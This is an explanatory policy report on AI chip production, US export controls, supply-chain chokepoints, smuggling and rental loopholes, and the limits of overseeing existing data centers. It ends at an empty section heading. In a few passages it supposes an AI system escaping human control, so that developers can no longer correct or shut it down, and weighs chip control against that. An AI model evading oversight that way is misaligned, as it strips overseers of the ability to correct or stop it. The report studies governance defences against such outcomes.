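# Control of AI chip production and the gaps in data-center oversight

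## How AI chips are made, where they go, and what the dispute is about

Modern AI systems run on specialized processors that very few companies can make. These AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They supply the computing power, or compute, for creating and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

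Policies of this kind are forms of upstream control, which covers the making and first sale of chips, including machines, fabrication, memory, packaging and export. Once the chips are in use in data centers, a government can also exercise downstream oversight, which means rules and checks on the data centers, on who uses the chips, and on what they use them for. People who worry about dangerous uses of AI disagree about how much upstream control can achieve without downstream oversight, and much of the disagreement depends on where chips come from and where they end up.

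### From design file to remote user

One example is the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers specify the circuit and then use design software, mostly from American firms, to turn the specification into a physical layout. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. The engineers follow a set of technical rules that the factory supplies for one production process, so the finished design cannot move to another factory without rework.

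The design files go to TSMC in Taiwan. Nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through this company, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Mask makers convert the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. Machines coat a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it to ultraviolet light in the pattern of the mask, and etch away the material left uncovered. They repeat this layer by layer over hundreds of steps, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines for it.

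Cutting the wafer yields individual dies. A die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver, so it can't work as an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC. For the H100, TSMC sets the die and six HBM stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them, a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Every leading AI chip needs a die, HBM and packaging, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that of these, HBM and packaging were scarce in 2025. A production step is a chokepoint when so few suppliers can perform it that whoever controls them can stop production.

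Nvidia and its partner companies build the finished chips into servers, commonly eight to a server, and the servers go into racks in a data center. These data centers are hard to overlook because they draw so much power. According to figures in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling.

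The owner of the chips may use them itself or rent them out, and most AI developers rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer who rents uses the chips over a network, without ever possessing them, and may be in another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Because chips can be rented from abroad, these shares do not show who is using them.

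At every step somebody is in a position to refuse, inspect or record something:

| Step | Who is in a position to act | What they could refuse | What they could inspect or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers, design-software firms | Software licenses, chip sales | Customers and order sizes |
| Lithography | ASML, the Dutch government | Machines, export licenses | The location of each machine |
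| Fabrication | TSMC, mask makers | A production run | Design files, number of wafers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks | Quantities and buyers |
| Packaging | TSMC | Final assembly | Number and type of finished chips |
| Server assembly | Nvidia and partner companies | Delivery | Serial numbers, destinations |
| Export | Governments | A license | Tested performance, buyer, intended users |
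| Data center | The operator | Space, power, network | Chips on site, power use |
| Remote use | The cloud provider | An account | Customer identity, hours of use |

Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* notes that Japanese firms sell nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for advanced lithography, and that both Japan and the Netherlands control exports of advanced lithography machines.

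Makers and exporters can refuse access to a chip only before delivery, after which that power belongs to whoever holds the chip. Sastry and colleagues observe that the holder can exclude a user, most crudely by disconnecting the chip from the network or the power supply.

### The export-control office and its yardstick

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of American technology. The Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* describes it as a licensing, regulatory and enforcement agency with its own special agents. BIS decides which goods need a license and for which destinations, rules on applications, and investigates violations. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Foreign direct product rules apply US export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan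 for a Chinese customer can need an American license. BIS can also attach conditions to a license. In January 2026, it moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required applicants to have an independent American laboratory test samples of the chips, to certify that the buyer screens its own customers, and to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

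These conditions apply to exporting a chip, which is a different transaction from renting one abroad. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a commenter who had pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries. The agency shared the concern and was still considering how to address it.

BIS needs a number that separates powerful chips from ordinary ones, and since 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP). AI arithmetic consists largely of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula counts each step as two operations:

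TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and half as many without it. BIS counts only the lower figure, 1,979 trillion. Datasheets already count a multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the factor of 2 is in that number, and the calculation is short:

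1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 performs half as many operations with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so its TPP is the same. When a chip's formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. Its 2023 rule set the main threshold for export licenses at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score. Its January 2026 policy made chips below 21,000 TPP eligible for case-by-case review if they also stayed under a memory bandwidth limit.

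Researchers tend to add up different chips using another unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity, by those of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Both H100-equivalents and TPP are based on specifications on paper, and neither measures how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with neighboring chips, which can matter a good deal when running finished models.

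### What compute governance is for

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power to influence which AI systems people build and how they use them. Sastry and colleagues give two main reasons for working through chips. The first is that the most capable models tend to be those with the most compute behind them. The second is that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy easily, whereas two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment. Authorities can detect large clusters of chips, exclude users from them, and measure their power. The supply chain is also highly concentrated, but this helps only with chips that have not yet been made or delivered, while detection, exclusion and measurement are possible for any large cluster already in operation.

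The authors group the possible uses into three categories. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, which could involve an international registry of AI chips or requiring cloud providers to report large jobs. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and how fast AI advances. Enforcement means ensuring that prohibitions are followed, for example by requiring several parties to consent before a risky project proceeds. The authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable. They also warn of threats to privacy and excessive concentration of power, and they would exempt small-scale computing.

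Much of the interest in compute governance comes from the possibility that withholding chips might slow or stop a company's or state's AI project that others judged dangerous. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that escapes human control, meaning that its developers can no longer correct it or shut it down, because it would still have to run on physical chips that somebody owns.

The number of chips that would have to be withheld from an AI project depends on whether it is training a model or using one. Training creates a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, usually on thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, to train GPT-4. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. According to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues, one copy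 of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, though a popular service runs many copies, and inference takes up most of the world's AI compute.

### Stock and flow

The flow is the new chips that suppliers deliver in a given period. The stock is all the working chips they have already delivered, wherever those chips are. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and expects 100,000 more next year, but its suppliers cut it off. The cutoff stops the new deliveries, but the country's existing chips keep working until they fail or their owners retire them. If those chips match the ones that trained GPT-4, they are enough for four training runs of that size at once, or for running 2,500 copies of a finished model at 40 chips per copy.

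The country does lose ground to other countries. If the world had a million such chips at the cutoff and later has two million, the country's share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though no chips have left its territory.

Existing rules make the same distinction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, even when the receiving company is located elsewhere. But according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the guidance did not require bona fide data-center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

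### The two positions

Advocates of upstream control argue that a government coalition that can direct ASML, TSMC and the memory makers can decide who receives new compute almost anywhere in the world, while dealing with a handful of companies instead of every data center. AI developers already want more chips than they can get, and each generation computes more per dollar than the one before. Advocates conclude that a project without new chips soon falls behind, and that suppliers can use the threat of a cutoff to influence buyers on other matters, including safety.

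Advocates of downstream oversight reply that all of this governs only the supply of new chips, so it cannot stop a project that already has enough. They argue that the existing stock is large and that its owners can put it to any use, often without any authority knowing who the users are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without a scheme that makes providers identify their customers. These advocates conclude that control has to extend to data centers.

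The two sides part on five points:

1. How fast old chips lose importance. Advocates of upstream control expect a stock without fresh supply to matter less and less. Their critics answer that an old chip can still run a dangerous model, whatever share of the world total it represents.
2. Whether access to new chips can buy influence over old ones. A supplier could demand inspection of everything a buyer already owns as the price of the next delivery. It is in dispute whether buyers would agree, and whether anyone could check that they had declared all their chips.
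3. How far the leverage reaches and how long it will last. China makes some AI chips of its own, smugglers bring in others, and the chokepoints lie in several countries whose governments would have to act together.
4. What oversight of data centers would take. Inspectors would have to find the sites, some of them possibly underground or inside other industrial buildings, and then learn what the chips are doing without exposing everyone's data.
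5. Which form of control would matter against an AI system acting outside human control. Such a system would begin on chips that already exist, so a halt in production would not switch it off. It might still limit how much computing power the system could gather later.

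## The case for control at the source: three supply bottlenecks

A government that wants to influence AI development could try to control the data, the algorithms, the skilled people, the finished models or the hardware. Sastry and colleagues compare these on four properties, and hardware is the only one that they rate high on every count:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
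|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability means that an authority can find what it wants to govern. A cluster for training a leading model contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, so its owner needs permits, a grid connection and industrial cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A regulator with a list of these sites can identify who is able to train a very large model, but can't tell from the list whether they are doing so.

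The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, and this property, called excludability, makes it possible to enforce a prohibition. Published ideas are not excludable. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But if the owner of a cluster notices a hacker using it, the owner can cut off the hacker's access and still has all the hardware.

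Computing power, unlike the expertise of a research team, can be quantified, so regulators can set a threshold and check it. Suppose an inspector knows that a site has 20,000 H100s. Each performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The whole site would then perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 146 days.

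The fourth property, concentration, strengthens the other three. When a handful of factories make nearly all the chips, their delivery records are the best available starting point for counting who owns how many, and they can exclude a buyer by refusing to supply it before there is any data center to find.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on AI use would not be enough without control of an input. One copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves or the developer can spread copies widely, so a regulator can't expect to find every deployment. Governments already control inputs to other technologies for this reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers precursor chemicals as well as the weapons, and states restrict sales of nuclear materials. For AI, the comparable inputs pass through ASML, TSMC and three memory makers.

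### ASML and the printing of fine patterns

Lithography determines the smallest feature that a factory can print on a chip. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, explains the limit with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest printable structure. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) is a measure of how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, use light of 193 nanometers and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an NA of 0.33. For equal k₁, CD is proportional to λ/NA, which is 193 / 1.35 = 143 nanometers for DUV and 13.5 / 0.33 = 41 nanometers for EUV, so EUV prints features about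 three and a half times smaller in a single exposure.

A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern across several DUV exposures. This takes more masks and process steps, each of which can introduce errors. Sastry and colleagues mention a view among analysts that such substitutes could produce high-end chips with a significant loss of efficiency. Chinese chipmakers depend on these methods, and how far they can take them affects how long the leverage will last.

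ASML's history suggests how long a rival maker of EUV machines would need. Developing the technology took decades and billions of dollars. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 but did not ship the first system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018. A successor with a numerical aperture of 0.55 took almost ten years of work before ASML released the first machine at full specification in 2025. ASML expects the successor to start supporting mass production in 2027. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and buys from 5,100 suppliers, including Carl Zeiss SMT, which helps it develop the projection optics. A competitor would have to reproduce much of that supplier network as well as the machine.

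ASML builds so few EUV machines a year that hardly any product of comparable importance would be easier to track one by one. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year, or five or six a month worldwide. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was investigating a similar increase for 2028. In October, the company warned that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both years (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the price of a machine above $150 million and the time to build one at 18 months.

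An ASML cutoff would nevertheless be slow to take effect. Chipmakers could no longer add new capacity, but the machines they had already installed would keep printing wafers. A new machine has to be installed and tested, and turning a silicon wafer into finished chips can then take up to six months. Losing even next month's deliveries might therefore not affect chip supply for most of a year, and the effect would be lost growth. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines and expected 65 more in a year, a ban on sales would keep output at the level of 300 machines instead of letting it grow by about a fifth.

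They could also make more AI chips on the same machines by using capacity that now goes to phone processors. If ASML were still willing to help, they could upgrade older machines too. ASML's recent EUV model processes 37 percent more wafers per hour than the one before it, and the company has upgraded machines already in customers' factories to the same specification.

Output would fall only as existing machines wore out, and about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold over 30 years are still in use. Withdrawing technicians, spare parts and software would presumably speed this up. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that customers rely on them heavily. But such a ban goes well beyond refusing to sell new machines, and it would affect every chip those factories make, including chips for cars and phones.

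### TSMC, the maker of the chips

TSMC's rivals can buy the same EUV machines, so its position depends on how it uses them. A chip factory prints and etches patterns on the wafer, deposits conducting and insulating films, and bombards the silicon with ions to adjust its electrical properties. This work is done in clean rooms because a speck of dust can destroy a chip. A process that works in the laboratory has little commercial use until most of the chips on each wafer function, and engineers spend a long time adjusting hundreds of steps to reach that point.

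Building the factory also takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A newcomer would have to commit billions of dollars before knowing whether its process would work, and its customers would have to adapt their designs to that process.

TSMC's lead has been growing. It had 69.9 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, with sales of $122.54 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Samsung came second with $12.63 billion. TSMC's share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Both market shares come from the research firm TrendForce and include simple chips as well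 as advanced ones. CNAS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent.

TSMC does have competitors at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had chips from their 2-nanometer processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. (The number names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, whose dies are much smaller than those in AI accelerators and so less likely to contain a fatal defect. Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* describes Samsung as still working to raise the proportion of good chips from its 2-nanometer process. Even so, if a coalition controlled only TSMC, buyers could try Intel or Samsung, so the coalition would want the United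 States and South Korea on its side.

TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins dies to memory. Nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS method, and in 2023 a shortage of CoWoS capacity was the main limit on production. TSMC has greatly expanded that capacity since then, but packaging can still hold up a large customer. CNAS cites reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging.

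A cutoff at TSMC would work much faster than one at ASML. If TSMC refused to start new wafers for a customer, those already in production could keep deliveries going for up to six months, but deliveries would stop at once if it refused to package or ship that customer's chips. A refusal takes effect sooner at steps closer to the finished product because fewer unfinished chips have already passed them.

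### Three makers of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. Stacking makes the memory faster, which matters most when a finished model is in use, because the AI chip must read the model's data from memory again for each piece of output.

HBM is hard to produce. CNAS estimates that a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and each new generation of AI chips carries more HBM. Even SK Hynix, the market leader, had trouble aligning data signals in its newest product, HBM4, according to TrendForce findings reported in the iNews24 article *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The problem delayed customer approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026.

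The economics of memory production have also discouraged newcomers. Memory companies build factories when prices are high, and the factories open years later, often into a glut. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. For the second quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives rounded shares of HBM revenue of 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The two South Korean companies still sell about four-fifths of the world's HBM.

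If all three memory makers stopped deliveries, TSMC could finish only as many AI chips as the memory stacks in storage allowed. Stocks are probably thin during a shortage, so the supply of finished chips might fall within weeks or a few months. If only Micron stopped, the Korean companies could not quickly replace its output because their factories are already full. But buyers with more money would outbid the rest for the remaining supply, so a partial cutoff would spread the loss among customers other than the intended target.

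### How law turns concentration into leverage

A supplier's market share gives a government leverage only if the government can tell that supplier which customers to refuse. The United States can give such orders to Nvidia and Micron because they are American companies. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are foreign, and the United States reaches them mainly through the foreign direct product rule.

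The rule has two tests. First, the product must fit a controlled description and be made either from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology or software. The second test concerns the product's destination or the parties to the deal. If a product meets both, American export law applies to it, even if it never enters the United States. Suppose a Chinese company orders a processor with the H100's performance from TSMC. TSMC's production lines contain American equipment, the chip's performance is far above the threshold, and the buyer is in a restricted country, so TSMC needs a license from BIS. Without one, it has to decline the order or risk penalties, which can include losing access to the American tools that keep its factories running. The buyer has few alternatives to TSMC, and those manufacturers also use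 American equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach in December 2024. It created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and controlled certain types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Companies had to comply with both changes by the end of that month. The agency's stated purpose was to limit China's ability to produce advanced chips that could support military modernization and weapons programs. Earlier controls focused on processors and the equipment to make them. The memory restrictions blocked a different route, in which a Chinese company would fabricate its own dies and buy HBM stacks from South Korea.

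ASML is subject to Dutch law as well as American rules. It needs a Dutch license to export even its DUV immersion machines, and the European Union added this requirement to its common control list in November 2025. The lithography chokepoint therefore depends on agreement between the American and Dutch governments, and the Dutch government has at times been reluctant.

Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, may not know what they are making, because a customer can describe a powerful AI chip as something else or order through a front company. BIS has responded by requiring foundries to check their customers. Under its due diligence rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced processor from a designer without approved or authorized status is a restricted data-center chip, unless it can establish otherwise through one of the routes the rule allows. This moves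 the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer. Because chip production is concentrated, BIS can impose this duty on a few foundries and packaging companies instead of investigating thousands of chip buyers.

The agency tightened this duty on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm client alert, explains that the new rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. The same rule, which also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips, kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. American jurisdiction over these chips therefore extends beyond hostile countries, although whether a shipment needs a license still depends on its destination and recipient.

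### The shortage of 2026

This leverage grows when chips are scarce, and in 2026 they were very scarce. Electricity for data centers had been the most common limit on AI expansion in the previous two years, but by May 2026, CNAS argued, chip production was the tightest limit. Five large American technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion that year, most of it on AI infrastructure, and chip factories could not keep up. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

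Chipmakers expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, and they lost money on the excess capacity. After these losses, TSMC and the large memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as demand for AI was taking off. At first, AI companies got around this by outbidding phone makers for space on existing production lines, but by late 2025 that space was running out. TSMC was running its 3-nanometer lines near or above planned capacity and postponing maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and had booked a planned factory in Arizona before construction began.

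Memory was at least as scarce, and some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent during 2025. The pressure continued into the autumn of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) put worldwide DRAM revenue above $192 billion for the third quarter. SK Hynix reported an 80 percent operating margin that quarter and had long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (2026).

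CNAS concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to decide carefully where each chip goes. A refused sale costs the seller little when another customer is waiting. In March 2026, regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to a newer product that American companies had already ordered. If there had been a glut, Nvidia would have lost the revenue and had much more reason to fight the restriction. The refused buyer is also in a weaker position during a shortage, because no other supplier has chips to spare.

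The argument is convincing within its scope, but CNAS applies it to competition with China. It recommends keeping chips from China, supplying allies and tightening controls on HBM. It does not propose that suppliers demand safety measures from American AI companies, which buy most of the chips. Scarcity would give suppliers leverage for such demands too, since a company that loses its place in the queue may wait years for another. But the queue consists of private contracts, so a government would need legal authority over those contracts, as well as over exports, to move a company to the back.

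Leverage from scarcity can also fade. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. If both are right, controlling memory will give a government more leverage than controlling fabrication for several years. Scarcity also raises the value of chips people already own. CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years before.

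### Fewer factories to watch

The case for upstream control holds even if chips are plentiful, because a narrow supply chain would make it possible to know how many exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what governments must do now to be able to restrain AI development later. Barnett envisions an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a certain size and gather large clusters into monitored data centers. Authorities would track chips from the factory to ensure that only those data centers received them.

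Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset" and recommends preserving it. When new chips come from few sources, they are easier to register as they enter the market, and an agreement would require inspectors at fewer plants. Barnett considers control at this stage considerably easier than tracing chips after they are sold. If factories spread to many countries, the change would be difficult to reverse, so the paper recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment even before governments decide whether to restrain AI. At a minimum, governments should allow the equipment to go only to places likely to comply with a future inspection regime.

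Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would likewise verify an agreement more by tracking chips through the supply chain than by searching for secret data centers. Inspectors may miss a hidden site, and better distributed training could let many small sites do the work of a large one, but every advanced chip has to come out of a factory that inspectors can watch. Inspectors would start from a factory count or an owner's declaration, then use cameras, visits or on-chip devices to make sure the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

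Current industrial policy conflicts with Barnett's advice, but less than it appears to. Governments in the United States, Europe and Asia are subsidizing domestic chip factories, partly because they fear depending on Taiwan, and CNAS favors cooperation among allies to make the supply chain more resilient. TSMC's planned $165 billion investment in Arizona will create more sites to inspect, but the same company will run them under the law of a government that already controls chip exports. An independent manufacturer with its own EUV machines, in a country that refused inspectors, would weaken oversight much more, because outsiders would have to estimate a flow of chips that they can now count.

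## The case that control of new chips leaves existing ones ungoverned

A coalition that controlled ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could count every new AI chip and decide who received it, but it would not control the chips it had already delivered. Critics of upstream control argue that those chips keep working without anyone's permission, that their owners can let other people use them, that some of them are not on any list, and that only a few are needed to run a dangerous model.

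### A delivered chip needs no permission to run

BIS decides whether to license an export before the sale, based on the chip, the buyer and the destination. Afterwards the owner of an H100 can run it for years with a building, electricity and cooling, and needs nothing more from BIS, Nvidia or TSMC. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, uses up its fuel, so its operator has to return to the supplier, which gives the supplier some continuing influence.

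The guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on May 31, 2026 illustrates how export rules treat new and existing chips differently. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 folded this requirement into a new worldwide license requirement, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new one. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in the guidance that it did. In the year between the announcement and the guidance, some sellers may have shipped chips to Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia, believing that they needed no license.

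BIS did not try to undo any such sales. The guidance lets bona fide data-center operators that otherwise follow the export rules continue the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips until further notice. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that the agency did not define a bona fide operator or say when it would issue further guidance.

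This is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem. The words "until further notice" suggest that BIS believes it could do more, and a ban on servicing would affect installed chips as they broke down. The agency chose to leave the chips alone, and another administration might choose differently. But to enforce an order to switch chips off, officials would need to know which data centers held them and have a way to check that they stayed off, and a license application filed before the sale provides neither.

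### The owner and the user can be different people

An AI developer in China that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can open an account with a data center in Malaysia that owns them lawfully and send its work there over the network. The chips stay in Malaysia, so there is no export to license. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) described this arrangement as generally permitted under the US rules of the time, subject to restrictions on certain end uses and screening against sanctions lists.

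*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese customers could be using at most that many, and companies elsewhere certainly rent much of the capacity. Still, the total is more than ten times the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken into China, so lawful rental could matter more than smuggling even if Chinese customers used only a tenth of the rentable capacity.

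Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real fraction. Finding out would require a customer-identification scheme like the one ChinaTalk considers necessary even to enforce existing policies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since restricted exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The use of a chip can also change after a sale without the chip being rented out. AI chips are general-purpose within a certain kind of arithmetic, so an owner who bought a cluster to recommend products to shoppers can use it to train a language model. A buyer's honest statement of purpose at the time of sale may therefore be wrong a year later.

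### Chips that are on no list

Sales records may not be enough to locate existing chips, because they can show who paid for a chip without showing where it is. According to Fortune (2025), a Singaporean official said in February 2025 that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from chips shipped to Singapore, although the company billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there. Large companies often buy through a regional office, so the difference alone is not a sign of wrongdoing. But a register based on invoices would have placed a fifth of Nvidia's sales in a country that had received hardly any of the chips.

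Shipping records have gaps too, and a seller's records of the end user are only as accurate as what the buyer said. As of June 2025, the Singaporean government had traced servers that may have contained Nvidia chips from the United States to Singapore and on to Malaysia, but did not know where they finally went (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Singapore charged four firms with false representation in a case about servers that took the same route (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

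Customs data show a similar problem on a larger scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two customs services can report different totals for other reasons, such as differences in how they classify the same goods, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't establish how much occurred.

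Epoch AI has also estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025, using two methods that should give about the same answer. One starts outside China, with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

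The other method estimates sales in the Chinese gray market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The combined estimate was 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

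Epoch AI compares its result with two earlier ones (the ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals):

| | CNAS, 2024 only | ChinaTalk, 2024–2025 | Epoch AI, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

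The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its second method. Some of the evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for restricted chips, and calculated from the sellers' stated stocks that about 100,000 H100s might be on offer, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. It seems safe to conclude that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. A more precise estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which is hard to infer from detected cases.

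Chips can also be missing from the lists without anyone breaking a law. Barnett suggests that a government expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips so that it would still have some that nobody monitored. Governments may also keep large numbers of chips in military data centers and refuse to include them in any count.

### The Megaspeed affair

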